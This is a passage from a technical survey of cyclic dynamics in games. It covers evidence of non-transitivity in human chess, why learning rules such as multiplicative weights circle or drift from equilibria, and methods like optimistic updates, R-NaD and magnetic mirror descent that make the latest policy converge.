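Czarnecki and colleagues say that such games exist for study and that people don't play them for fun. This is a reasonable description of Blotto, but hidden information and simultaneous moves may be a better explanation. Good players of these games, unlike good chess players, have to mix strategies, so cycles persist even among the strongest strategies. Eight of the nine games in the study are board games with perfect information. The ninth is StarCraft, where the sample is least reliable. The hypothesis is therefore weakest for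 games like full-scale poker, which people do play for fun.

### Evidence from human players

Search programs may not play like people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used online chess records in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*. They describe their data as over one billion games, but they sampled 120,000 a month from the website Lichess for 2013 to 2020, or about 11.5 million in total. They also used games from a second site for 2019.

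They grouped players into bands by rating and treated each band as one strategy. The payoff between two bands was the average result of their games, with both colours counted equally. For pairs of bands with no games, they used the result that Elo's formula predicts. They then measured cluster sizes and counted loops of three bands in which each beat the next. Both measures peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, in every year and on both sites. When they repeated the population experiment with these payoffs, populations of 50 or more reached the strongest strategies.

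The peak is hard to interpret. A rating band contains players of many styles, so a loop between three bands doesn't show that three styles counter one another. Neighbouring bands should score almost evenly against each other, so a little luck can reverse the result and create a loop. Such accidental loops require at least one result from real games, because three results filled in from Elo's formula can never form a loop. Very weak and very strong players are rare, so their part of the table probably has the most cells filled in from the formula.

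Cycles would then seem most common where most people play, which is where Sanjaya and colleagues found them. They instead attribute the overlap to the many counter-strategies at this level, which they say keep players from improving. Checking whether the same cycles appear in two separate halves of the data would help decide between the two explanations. Until then, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) goes too far in citing the study as proof that transitivity fails in human chess.

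Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, applied the same method to just over 10,000 human games of xiangqi and again found most cycling at medium ratings. That is very little data for a table of results between rating bands. Fifty bands, for instance, would make 1,225 pairs, with only about eight games for each.

They also report a loop among three successive checkpoints of a xiangqi program trained by self-play. The first beat the second with probability 0.62, the second beat the third with probability 0.54, and the third apparently beat the first with probability 0.63, though the paper names the wrong pair for that last figure. Each pair played at least 100 games. The standard error for 100 games is about 0.05, so the 0.54 could easily come from an even match. Even if the loop is real, forgetting could explain it.

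Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, compared individual players instead of bands. They looked for the strongest pattern in the results of 4.7 million Lichess games between highly rated players. In their method, this pattern is always either a ranking or a cycle. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, it was a ranking. StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

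This result fits a narrow tip, but it can't test the rest of the hypothesis because the sample has no average players. It also concerns only the main pattern, so smaller cycles could exist alongside it. Still, the chess results looked more transitive with more games per pair, as one would expect if some apparent cycles were noise.

### Why similar players look transitive

How cyclic a game looks also depends on how similar the sampled agents are. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) proves that if payoffs change smoothly with the agents' traits, a group usually comes closer to a perfect ranking as its members become more alike. Small differences between agents then affect payoffs almost as differences in rating would, with a smaller cyclic correction. Halving the spread of traits typically reduces the ratio of the cyclic part to the transitive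 part to about a quarter of its former value, measured by average squared payoffs.

This happens even in the disc game. In a small group of agents near the point (0.5, 0), v's payoff against w is approximately 0.5(w₂ − v₂), so the agent with the lower second coordinate wins. The agents can be ranked almost perfectly, even though the game as a whole is purely cyclic. For the same reason, a few neighbouring checkpoints can look like steady progress, and top chess players may look transitive partly because they play alike.

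A sample can also miss cycles because it lacks an unusual strategy. Cebra and Strang mention research on Go that found agents that beat superhuman programs but lose to human amateurs. The superhuman programs easily beat amateurs, so the three form a loop among players of very different strength. A perfectly layered game couldn't contain such a loop, and a sample of ordinary search programs would probably miss it.

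The rule about similar agents need not hold at an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space, such as the centre of the disc. A small change in an agent there gives it no first-order advantage over its neighbours, so the transitive part shrinks as fast as the cyclic part. With two or more traits, cycles can persist there however similar the agents become.

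## Why do learning rules circle an equilibrium?

In the disc game, learners that take small gradient steps circle the equilibrium instead of settling on it. They circle because of how the players' updates interact, which can be seen even in a game where each player picks a single number.

### The smallest example

One player chooses a number x, the other chooses a number y, and the first pays the second f(x, y) = xy. The first player wants xy to be small, and the second wants it to be large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, because at any other point at least one player can gain by changing their number.

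A gradient step moves each number in the direction that helps its player most, by the slope times a step size h. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players move at once, the new values are

$$x' = x - h y, \qquad y' = y + h x$$

Squaring both and adding them cancels the cross terms:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + h^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

Every step therefore takes the players further from equilibrium. With a step size of h = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so the distance doubles in ln 4 / ln 1.01, or about 140 steps. One lap takes about 63 steps, so each lap is 37% wider than the one before. Smaller steps only slow the spiral down. With h = 0.01, the distance doubles in about 13,900 steps.

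In the limit of infinitely small steps, x changes at rate −y and y at rate x. The squared distance from equilibrium then changes at rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the path is a circle. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, compare this motion to a mass on a spring, where the energy stays constant as the distance does here. Their example is matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match.

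The outward drift also depends on both players moving at the same time. If the second player responds to the new x instead of the old one, the quantity x² + y² − hxy stays constant. For h below 2, the points then stay on an ellipse without converging to the equilibrium.

### Multiplicative weights and regret

In rock-paper-scissors a policy consists of probabilities, which have to stay positive and add up to 1. Multiplicative weights is a standard learning rule that keeps them that way. It multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's payoff, then rescales:

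$$x_j(t+1) = \frac{x_j(t)\, e^{\eta u_j(t)}}{\sum_k x_k(t)\, e^{\eta u_k(t)}}$$

Here x_j is the probability of action j, u_j is its average payoff against the opponent's current policy, and η is the step size.

Take self-play from the mixture (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with η = 1. Against a copy of this policy, rock earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, paper earns 0.3 and scissors earns −0.2. The rule multiplies the three probabilities by 0.90, 1.35 and 0.82, and rescaling gives the second row:

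| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0300 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.0282 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.0259 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.0235 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.0213 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.0188 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.0157 |

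The favourite move changes from rock to paper to scissors. Exploitability falls for two updates and then rises well above its starting value, so a researcher who stopped measuring after the second update would see steady improvement.

Theorists usually judge such rules by regret. A player's regret is the average payoff of the best single action in hindsight, minus the average payoff the player actually received:

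$$\text{Reg}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\max_j \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} u_j(t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} u(t)\right]$$

where u(t) is the payoff of the policy played in round t. Low regret means that no fixed action would have done much better over the whole run. It places almost no limit on how the policy moves from round to round.

### Why continuous learning keeps coming back

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of rules called "follow the regularised leader". Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned, and plays the mixture of actions that maximises the expected total minus a penalty. An entropy penalty, which favours even mixtures, gives multiplicative weights, and a squared penalty gives a form of gradient ascent. The penalty only affects how totals become probabilities and doesn't change the payoffs,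 unlike the penalties that later methods use to make the latest policy settle.

In continuous time, each player's regret falls in proportion to 1/t whatever the opponents do. But if a two-player zero-sum game has an interior equilibrium, meaning one that gives every action a positive probability, the policies don't converge. From almost every starting point, they return arbitrarily close to where they began infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

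We can describe each player by the differences between the running totals of their actions. How fast these differences change depends on the opponent's policy, not the player's own. As a result, a small cloud of starting points may stretch and bend, but its volume stays the same, so it can't shrink to a single point.

**Bounded orbits.** Preserved volume alone isn't enough. It also holds for the two drivers choosing a side of the road, but there the total for one side grows without limit and both drivers settle on that side. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, a conserved quantity rules this out. For multiplicative weights it amounts to a measure of distance from the equilibrium (x*, y*), added up over both players. With u for the first player's payoff, it changes at the rate

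$$\big[u(x, y) - u(x^*, y)\big] + \big[-u(x, y) + u(x, y^*)\big]$$

The u(x, y) terms cancel because the game is zero-sum. The other two cancel because the equilibrium is interior. A player who uses every action at equilibrium must be indifferent between them, so u(x*, y) and u(x, y*) both equal the value of the game. The distance therefore stays constant, and the differences between totals stay bounded.

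Poincaré's theorem then implies recurrence. Intuitively, a cloud that keeps its volume inside a bounded region eventually runs out of unvisited space and must overlap its earlier positions.

A result for "almost every starting point" could in principle exclude self-play, since pairs of identical policies have zero volume among all pairs. In rock-paper-scissors, though, self-play can be shown directly to cycle. The payoffs of the three moves always sum to zero, and a policy's average payoff against a copy of itself is zero, so in continuous time the product of the three probabilities stays constant and the policy moves around a closed loop.

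Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that when a game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon every action that no equilibrium uses. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three, its probability would fade to zero while the policy kept circling among the rest. If the only equilibrium is a single pure strategy for each player, the policies converge to it, so in the earlier example with an expert who beats everyone, the learner would settle on the expert.

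### Why finite steps drift outward

Real training takes finite steps, and the last column of the table shows what they do. The product of the three probabilities is largest, at 1/27 or about 0.037, for the uniform policy, and zero once the policy has dropped a move. It falls at every update. Each update divides it by Z³, where Z is the denominator in the multiplicative weights formula. Because e^a is at least 1 + a,

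$$Z = \sum_k x_k e^{\eta u_k} \;\ge\; \sum_k x_k (1 + \eta u_k) = 1$$

The last step relies on the policy's average payoff against its copy being zero. Z equals 1 only at the uniform policy, so the product shrinks at any other policy.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove more generally that when a game has an interior equilibrium, multiplicative weights moves away from it and towards the boundary, where some action has probability zero. The result also holds for different step sizes, decreasing step sizes and other penalties. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proves the result for multiplicative weights and describes what happens near the boundary. If the game has a single equilibrium and it is interior, then for small enough steps the strategies cycle, with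 at least two probabilities repeatedly falling arbitrarily close to zero and then recovering.

Noise doesn't stop strategies from drifting away from the equilibrium. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that play converges to the boundary of the strategy space even when players update on the results of randomly sampled actions, and *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) shows that random noise causes an outward drift on average even in continuous time.

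Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, argue that the motion is also chaotic. They follow a cloud of starting points in the space of running totals. The cloud's volume grows exponentially, by a factor of roughly 1 plus a multiple of η² per step, as long as all probabilities stay above some fixed level. Two nearly identical runs can then double their separation in a number of steps proportional to 1/η². The exceptions are games where every payoff is one number for the row minus another for the column, which include the purely transitive games in the earlier split by Balduzzi and colleagues.

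The same argument gives another proof of the drift. A running total can change only by a limited amount per step, so the cloud's volume can grow no faster than a power of time. Exponential growth would eventually exceed that limit, so some runs must get close to the boundary before then.

"Chaotic" is a strong word for this. The xy game would also count as chaotic by the same test, because the gap between two runs doubles every 140 steps, even though one short formula predicts every run. Chaos normally also requires the motion to stay in a bounded region, and running totals may not stay in one. It is still reasonable to warn that small differences between two training runs can change which strategy the latest policy favours at a given moment.

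### Why the average does better

The average of all the policies played can approach equilibrium even while the latest one moves away. In a two-player zero-sum game, write x̄ and ȳ for the two players' average policies over T rounds, and ū for the first player's average payoff. Payoffs are linear in the probabilities, so the payoff of a fixed action averaged over the rounds equals its payoff against the opponent's average policy. The two regrets are therefore

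$$\text{Reg}_1 = \max_x u(x, \bar y) - \bar u, \qquad \text{Reg}_2 = \bar u - \min_y u(\bar x, y)$$

Adding them cancels ū. Adding and subtracting the value of the game v then gives

$$\text{Reg}_1 + \text{Reg}_2 = \underbrace{\big[v - \min_y u(\bar x, y)\big]}_{\text{exploitability of } \bar x} + \underbrace{\big[\max_x u(x, \bar y) - v\big]}_{\text{exploitability of } \bar y}$$

If both players' regrets go to zero, so do the exploitabilities of their average policies. In self-play the two players are identical, so the average policy's exploitability equals its regret. The seven policies in the table average (0.26, 0.48, 0.26), which has an exploitability of 0.22. Only one of the seven has a lower exploitability, even though the run hasn't completed its first cycle around the equilibrium.

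Multiplicative weights keeps regret low because no probability can exceed 1. An action with a very high total payoff would have a very high probability, so the player would already be earning most of that payoff. With n actions, a uniform start and payoffs between −1 and 1, this reasoning gives

$$\text{Reg}(T) \le \frac{\ln n}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{2}$$

A small η reduces the second term but makes the first one shrink more slowly. The best η gives a bound of √(2 ln n / T), which is about 0.015 for three actions and 10,000 rounds. Making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. Cheung points out that if η stays fixed as training continues, the bound never falls below a level proportional to η, so a guarantee of convergence needs an η that shrinks over time or is set for a planned number of rounds.

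The guarantee also requires a fixed game. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studies games whose payoffs change periodically while the equilibrium stays the same. Continuous-time learning remained recurrent in these games, but the average policies did not always converge to the equilibrium.

### Why averaging is hard with neural networks

Averaging the weights of a neural network's saved checkpoints is not the same as averaging their policies. Suppose a toy network has two weights, a and b, and plays rock with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ab)). The weights (3, 3) and (−3, −3) produce the same policy, which plays rock more than 99.9% of the time. Their average, (0, 0), plays rock only half the time.

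Drawing one saved checkpoint at random before each game gives the true average policy. But this requires storing the checkpoints, and long runs produce many of them. Fictitious play, which trains against the opponent's average past behaviour, has the same storage problem.

The regret guarantee relies on payoffs being linear in the quantities that the learning rule adjusts. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* that a network's losses need not even be convex in its weights, in which case an equilibrium in those weights may not exist. Even a perfect average of the checkpoints might therefore be exploitable. Cheung and Piliouras report that averaging still seems to work well in practice for generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, though it does not necessarily converge. For self-play,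 the lack of a guarantee for networks makes it more attractive to change the learning rule so that the latest policy settles, as optimistic and regularised methods are designed to do.

### Separating the pull from the rotation

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, offer a way to tell when gradient learning will circle. Collect every player's gradient into one list ξ, and let J be the matrix that records how each entry of ξ changes with each parameter. Any such matrix splits into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

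$$J = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}(J + J^{\top}), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(J - J^{\top})$$

If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game. All players are then in effect descending a single function, as one network does in ordinary training, and there is no rotation. If S is zero everywhere, the game is Hamiltonian, a term from the physics of systems that conserve energy. In continuous time, gradient learning then keeps the length of ξ constant. In the xy game ξ = (y, −x), so

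$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is purely antisymmetric, and the constant length of ξ is the radius of the circle.

Most games have both parts. Suppose each player in the xy game also incurs a small penalty for moving away from zero, so that f = xy + 0.05x² − 0.05y². With h = 0.1, the squared distance shrinks by about 1% per step instead of growing by 1%. A weak pull can therefore outweigh a strong rotation if the steps are small enough.

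This split resembles the earlier split into transitive and cyclic parts, and the two agree in simple cases. If payoffs are differences in ratings, each player climbs the same rating function, so A is zero. In the disc game, S is zero. But the earlier split averages payoffs over a whole set of agents, while this one describes how gradients change near the learners' current parameters.

The decomposition that defines Hamiltonian games splits the derivatives of the gradient field, though people often describe it as splitting the field itself. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) does split the field itself, and replaces the Hamiltonian games with a broader class. This class includes the field (2x, −2y), which preserves area but doesn't rotate. Learners that move against this field, as in gradient descent, approach zero in x and diverge in y.

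### Which results need which assumptions

Zero-sum payoffs don't by themselves make a game Hamiltonian. The field (2x, −2y) comes from a zero-sum game in which one player minimises x² + y² and the other maximises it. The two ideas coincide when the payoff has the form xᵀMy for some matrix M and the players' choices have no limits. For finite games, the requirements are:

| Result | Zero-sum payoffs? | Interior equilibrium? |
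|---|---|---|
| Volume of running totals stays constant (continuous time) | Not needed | Not needed |
| Policies return near their starting point (continuous time) | Needed, with some extensions | Needed; otherwise unused actions fade first |
| Multiplicative weights has low regret | Not needed | Not needed |
| Average policies approach equilibrium | Needed | Not needed |
| Multiplicative weights moves away from equilibrium (finite steps) | Needed, with some extensions | Needed; otherwise it applies among the actions that equilibria use |
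| Volume of running totals grows exponentially (finite steps, away from the boundary) | Needed, with some extensions | Not needed |

One extension covers networks of players in which each pair plays its own zero-sum game. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) extends recurrence further, to a class of many-player games with conflicting interests that need not be zero-sum.

Outside zero-sum games, low regret guarantees only that average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint patterns of play from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a proof that such a pattern can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning actions for which a particular alternative is always better, no matter what the other players do.

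## What makes the latest policy settle at an equilibrium?

Gradient learning spirals outward in the game xy, but either of two changes to the update makes it spiral inward. Players can respond to a forecast of the opponent's next position, or each can be penalized for straying from a reference point.

### Looking ahead

Korpelevich published the first of these methods, extragradient, in 1976. The players take an ordinary step to a trial point, go back, and take the real step using the slopes at the trial point. With step size h, the trial point is (x − hy, y + hx), so the real step gives

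$$x' = x - h(y + hx) = (1 - h^2)x - hy, \qquad y' = y + h(x - hy) = (1 - h^2)y + hx$$

Squaring and adding cancels the cross terms again:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 - h^2 + h^4)(x^2 + y^2)$$

The factor, which was 1 + h² for a plain step, is now below 1 for every h between 0 and 1. With h = 0.1, 500 plain steps leave the players 12 times as far from equilibrium as they started, while 500 extragradient steps bring them to one-twelfth of their starting distance. A plain step follows the tangent to the circle, so it ends outside the circle. An extragradient step uses the direction at the trial point, which is turned inward just enough for the step to end inside the circle.

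Extragradient calculates the slopes twice per step. A cheaper version, called optimistic, reuses the slopes from the previous step and assumes that they will change by the same amount again:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h(2y_t - y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h(2x_t - x_{t-1})$$

With h = 0.1, the optimistic version eventually multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 0.9899 per step. This is close to extragradient's 0.9901 and takes half as many gradient computations. But the optimistic version stops converging when h reaches about 0.58, whereas extragradient converges until h reaches 1.

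### Optimistic multiplicative weights

The same forecast works for policies made of probabilities. Optimistic multiplicative weights replaces the latest payoff u_j(t) in the multiplicative weights formula with 2u_j(t) − u_j(t−1):

$$x_j(t+1) = \frac{x_j(t)\, e^{\eta [2u_j(t) - u_j(t-1)]}}{\sum_k x_k(t)\, e^{\eta [2u_k(t) - u_k(t-1)]}}$$

*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results on this rule. Daskalakis and Panageas proved in 2019 that the latest policies converge if a two-player zero-sum game has a single equilibrium. Wei and colleagues showed in 2021 that the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per update, but that the proportion depends on the game. In 2024 Cai, Farina and colleagues showed that for any number of updates T, there is a game with two actions per player in which the latest policies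 are still exploitable by a fixed amount after T updates. The rule still converges in each of these games, but no single number of updates is enough to bring exploitability below that amount in all of them.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain the delay by tracking the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(x^*, x) = \sum_j x^*_j \ln \frac{x^*_j}{x_j}$$

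Summed over both players, this is the distance from equilibrium that stays constant in continuous time. They prove that, for small enough steps, each optimistic update reduces this distance by an amount proportional to η² times the variance of each player's payoffs under the current policy. If a player has two actions whose payoffs differ by Δ and picks one of them with probability p, this variance is p(1 − p)Δ². At p = 0.5 it is 0.25Δ², but at p = 0.001 it is about 250 times smaller. An update therefore makes almost no progress when both policies are close to the edge of the strategy space, where some actions have almost no probability.

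Learners spend more time near the edge when the equilibrium is close to it. In the worst case, the number of updates needed grows exponentially with 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. The researchers also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a better proof could not remove the exponential growth. This is a serious limitation for games where good play includes rare actions, such as an occasional bluff.

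The delay also depends on how one measures error. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that in games with two actions per player, when learning starts from uniform policies, the least exploitable pair of policies among the first T has an exploitability of at most about 1/√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. Yet in some of these games all T pairs are still far from the equilibrium probabilities, so a policy can be hard to exploit without being close to equilibrium. Finding the least exploitable pair also requires measuring exploitability, which is impractical in large games.

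Extragradient also has a multiplicative-weights version. In *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) use a very large trial step, which almost reaches a best response, and then a small real step. They prove that this method converges geometrically in games with a single equilibrium, again at a speed that depends on the game. In their experiments, it matched or beat optimistic gradient learning. They describe optimistic multiplicative weights as weak in practice.

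Forecasting can also help in games with more than two players. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove that the latest policy converges geometrically with forecasting in a class of many-player games with conflicting interests, under a mild condition on the game. They also show that the same method without a forecast moves away from equilibrium geometrically in the simpler games of this class, where payoffs are sums over pairs of players.

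### Playing the average

Another way to make the latest policy settle is to play the average. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, turn any learning rule whose average policy converges into one whose latest policy converges:

1. Each player runs the original rule in private, which proposes a policy x(t).
2. The player actually plays the average of all proposals so far.
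3. The player observes ū(t), the payoff of each action against the opponent's average.
4. From this, the player works out what each action would have earned against the opponent's latest proposal, and gives that result to the private rule.

Step 4 works because the payoff against an average of t proposals is the average of t payoffs, so subtracting the earlier ones leaves the newest:

$$u(t) = t\,\bar u(t) - (t-1)\,\bar u(t-1)$$

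The private rules therefore receive the same payoffs as if the players had used the rules' proposals. With three actions, payoffs between −1 and 1, and optimistic multiplicative weights as the private rule, the players' average exploitability after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.0004. The earlier bound for plain multiplicative weights was 0.015, and it applied only to the average policy.

This is a large improvement for small games, but it doesn't help much with neural networks, whose policies are hard to average. The calculation in step 4 also requires every player to use the method. If the others don't, a player can detect unusually high regret and switch to an ordinary rule.

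Cai and colleagues also compare the speeds that researchers have proved for two-player zero-sum games, with no constants that depend on the payoffs. The table ignores logarithms and fixed factors:

| Method | Error after T updates | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Extragradient or optimistic gradient | 1/√T | Holds at every T |
| Accelerated versions of these | 1/T | Holds at every T |
| Playing the average, with optimistic multiplicative weights | 1/T | Holds at every T, if all players use it |
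| Fixed penalty, chosen for a known T | 1/T | Holds only at the end |
| Shrinking penalty | 1/T^(1/4) | Holds at every T |

Fasoulakis and colleagues give 1/√T as the best known convergence rate for all such games, but the table lists faster methods. No method that uses only gradients can converge faster than 1/T.

Learning is slower when players see only the payoff of the action they took, as they do in most real games. Playing the average then shrinks the error at a rate of 1/T^(1/5) over T rounds, because players have to repeat each policy many times to estimate the other payoffs. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) cites a proof that players who do not communicate can achieve a rate of 1/T^(1/4) at best, and presents a method meant to reach that limit without the drawbacks of earlier ones. At that rate, making the error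 ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

### Adding a penalty

A penalty changes the game instead of the forecast. As the earlier example with a small penalty showed, this can also turn the spiral in the game xy inward. For a penalty of any strength α, the payoff is

$$f(x, y) = xy + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}x^2 - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}y^2$$

A plain gradient step now shrinks each player's own number a little before adding the rotation:

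$$x' = (1 - \alpha h)x - hy, \qquad y' = (1 - \alpha h)y + hx$$

Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance by (1 − αh)² + h². The distance shrinks only if h is less than 2α/(1 + α²), which is roughly twice the penalty strength when α is small. With α = 0.1, the earlier example's step of 0.1 shrinks it, but a step of 0.3 increases the squared distance by 3%.

If α = h, this step is identical to an extragradient step, so looking ahead acts like a penalty in this game. But looking ahead always pulls towards the equilibrium, while a designer has to choose where to centre a penalty. Here the penalty is centred at zero, which happens to be the equilibrium.

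In general a penalty moves the solution. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, use the game (x − 1)(y − 1), whose equilibrium is (1, 1), with the same penalty centred on zero. Setting both slopes to zero gives the new solution:

$$x = \frac{1 + \alpha}{1 + \alpha^2}, \qquad y = \frac{1 - \alpha}{1 + \alpha^2}$$

For α = 0.1, the players settle at about (1.09, 0.89), which is not the original equilibrium. To reach that equilibrium, they have to weaken the penalty over time or move its centre.

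### R-NaD and DeepNash

Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD, moves the centre. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it in three steps:

1. **Penalise.** Choose a reference policy for each player. When a player takes action a, subtract α ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) from that player's reward and add it to the opponent's. This discourages actions that the player now uses more often than the reference does, and it keeps the game zero-sum.
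2. **Solve.** Let both players learn in the modified game until they stop changing. In continuous time, the KL divergence from the solution, which would stay constant without the penalty, now falls all the way to zero.
3. **Move the reference.** Use the solution as the new reference policy, and repeat.

The researchers illustrate this with matching pennies, where the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and the equilibrium is to play heads half the time. Both players start with a reference policy that plays heads 99.9% of the time, and α is 0.2. The first row of solutions below agrees with theirs, and solving the same equations again gives the others:

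| Round | Player 1 plays heads | Player 2 plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty never gets weaker, but it stops mattering once the reference reaches the equilibrium, because the policy can then stay close to the reference without losing any payoff. The sequence of exact solutions provably converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

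Perolat and colleagues used R-NaD to train DeepNash to play Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A player can set up the pieces in about 10^66 ways, so it is impractical to search through what the opponent might have, and DeepNash doesn't search. Its neural network learns the set-up and the moves by self-play, and after a fixed number of training steps the current policy gradually replaces the old reference policy.

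In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, which placed it third among all ranked players there. With only 50 matches, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. DeepNash was the first expert-level Stratego program. Existing programs had played only at amateur level, and it won over 97% of its games against them.

The results don't show how close DeepNash came to equilibrium, because calculating a best response is intractable in Stratego. The proof for R-NaD assumes exact solutions, while DeepNash uses estimated payoffs and stops each round early. The network also gave every move some probability, which led to occasional blunders. To reduce these, the researchers removed very unlikely moves during training and filtered out obvious mistakes during play. DeepNash's strength is therefore evidence for the whole system,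 not for R-NaD alone.

### Magnetic mirror descent

R-NaD nearly solves one game before moving to the next. Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced, needs only one simple update, repeated throughout training:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \Big[ \sum_a \pi(a)\, q_t(a) \;-\; \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t) \Big]$$

The first term is the policy's average payoff, where q_t(a) is the payoff of action a against the opponent's current policy. Maximizing it alone would give a best response. The second term penalizes moving away from a reference policy ρ, called the magnet, which is often uniform. The third penalizes moving away from the current policy, so a small η means a small step.

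For a list of probabilities, the update has a simple solution:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \big[\pi_t(a)\, \rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta q_t(a)}\big]^{1/(1 + \alpha\eta)}$$

With α = 0, this update is multiplicative weights. With a uniform magnet and α = η = 0.5, one update moves the earlier rock-paper-scissors mixture from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.446, 0.348, 0.206) and lowers its exploitability from 0.30 to 0.24. The same step without the magnet lowers exploitability only to 0.29, and later steps would raise it again.

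Let L be the largest absolute payoff. The theorem guarantees that if η is at most α/L² and both players update simultaneously, the KL divergence from the solution of the penalised game falls by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per update, without averaging or forecasts. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and α = η = 0.1, the divergence at least halves every 70 updates.

If the magnet is uniform, the solution is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(q(a)/α). Better actions are more likely, but no action is ruled out. With n actions per player, the players' average exploitability is at most α ln n. A smaller α therefore gives a better solution but requires smaller steps. Reducing both α and η from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the exploitability bound ten times lower, but halving the divergence can then take about 6,900 updates instead of about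 69.

To approach an equilibrium of the original game, Sokota and colleagues shrink the penalty weight α during training. In Kuhn poker, they set both α and the step size η to 1/√t at update t. If the target stayed still and the theorem applied, the divergence from the target would fall by a factor of 1 + 1/t at update t, or T + 1 over T updates. The initial error would keep shrinking toward zero, but more and more slowly. If α and η each shrank as 1/t instead, the pull toward the target would weaken too quickly to remove all of the initial error.

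This is only a rough guide, because the target moves as α changes. Sokota and colleagues left the proof for the shrinking-penalty case to future work. The 1/T^(1/4) result in the earlier table shows that a shrinking penalty can work, but it doesn't cover every rule or schedule.

They also tried keeping α fixed and letting the magnet slowly follow the current policy, much like a continuous version of R-NaD. This also converged in small games, sometimes much faster than shrinking the penalty, but again they had no proof of convergence.

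### From tables to neural networks

The theorem covers games with several decisions only if the algorithm stores a policy in sequence form, as the probabilities of whole sequences of a player's own moves. Reinforcement learning normally adjusts the action probabilities at each decision separately. Sokota and colleagues have no proof for that version, even when a table lists every probability and the payoffs are exact.

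Magnetic mirror descent nevertheless converged in all four small games tested, the largest of which, Leduc poker, has 9,300 possible histories before the end of a game. Its latest policy was about as good as the average policy from counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for poker that keeps regret low at every decision. An improved version of CFR performed best. In Leduc poker, an earlier penalty method related to R-NaD needed 200,000 updates to reach an exploitability of 0.08, while magnetic mirror descent needed fewer than 1,000.

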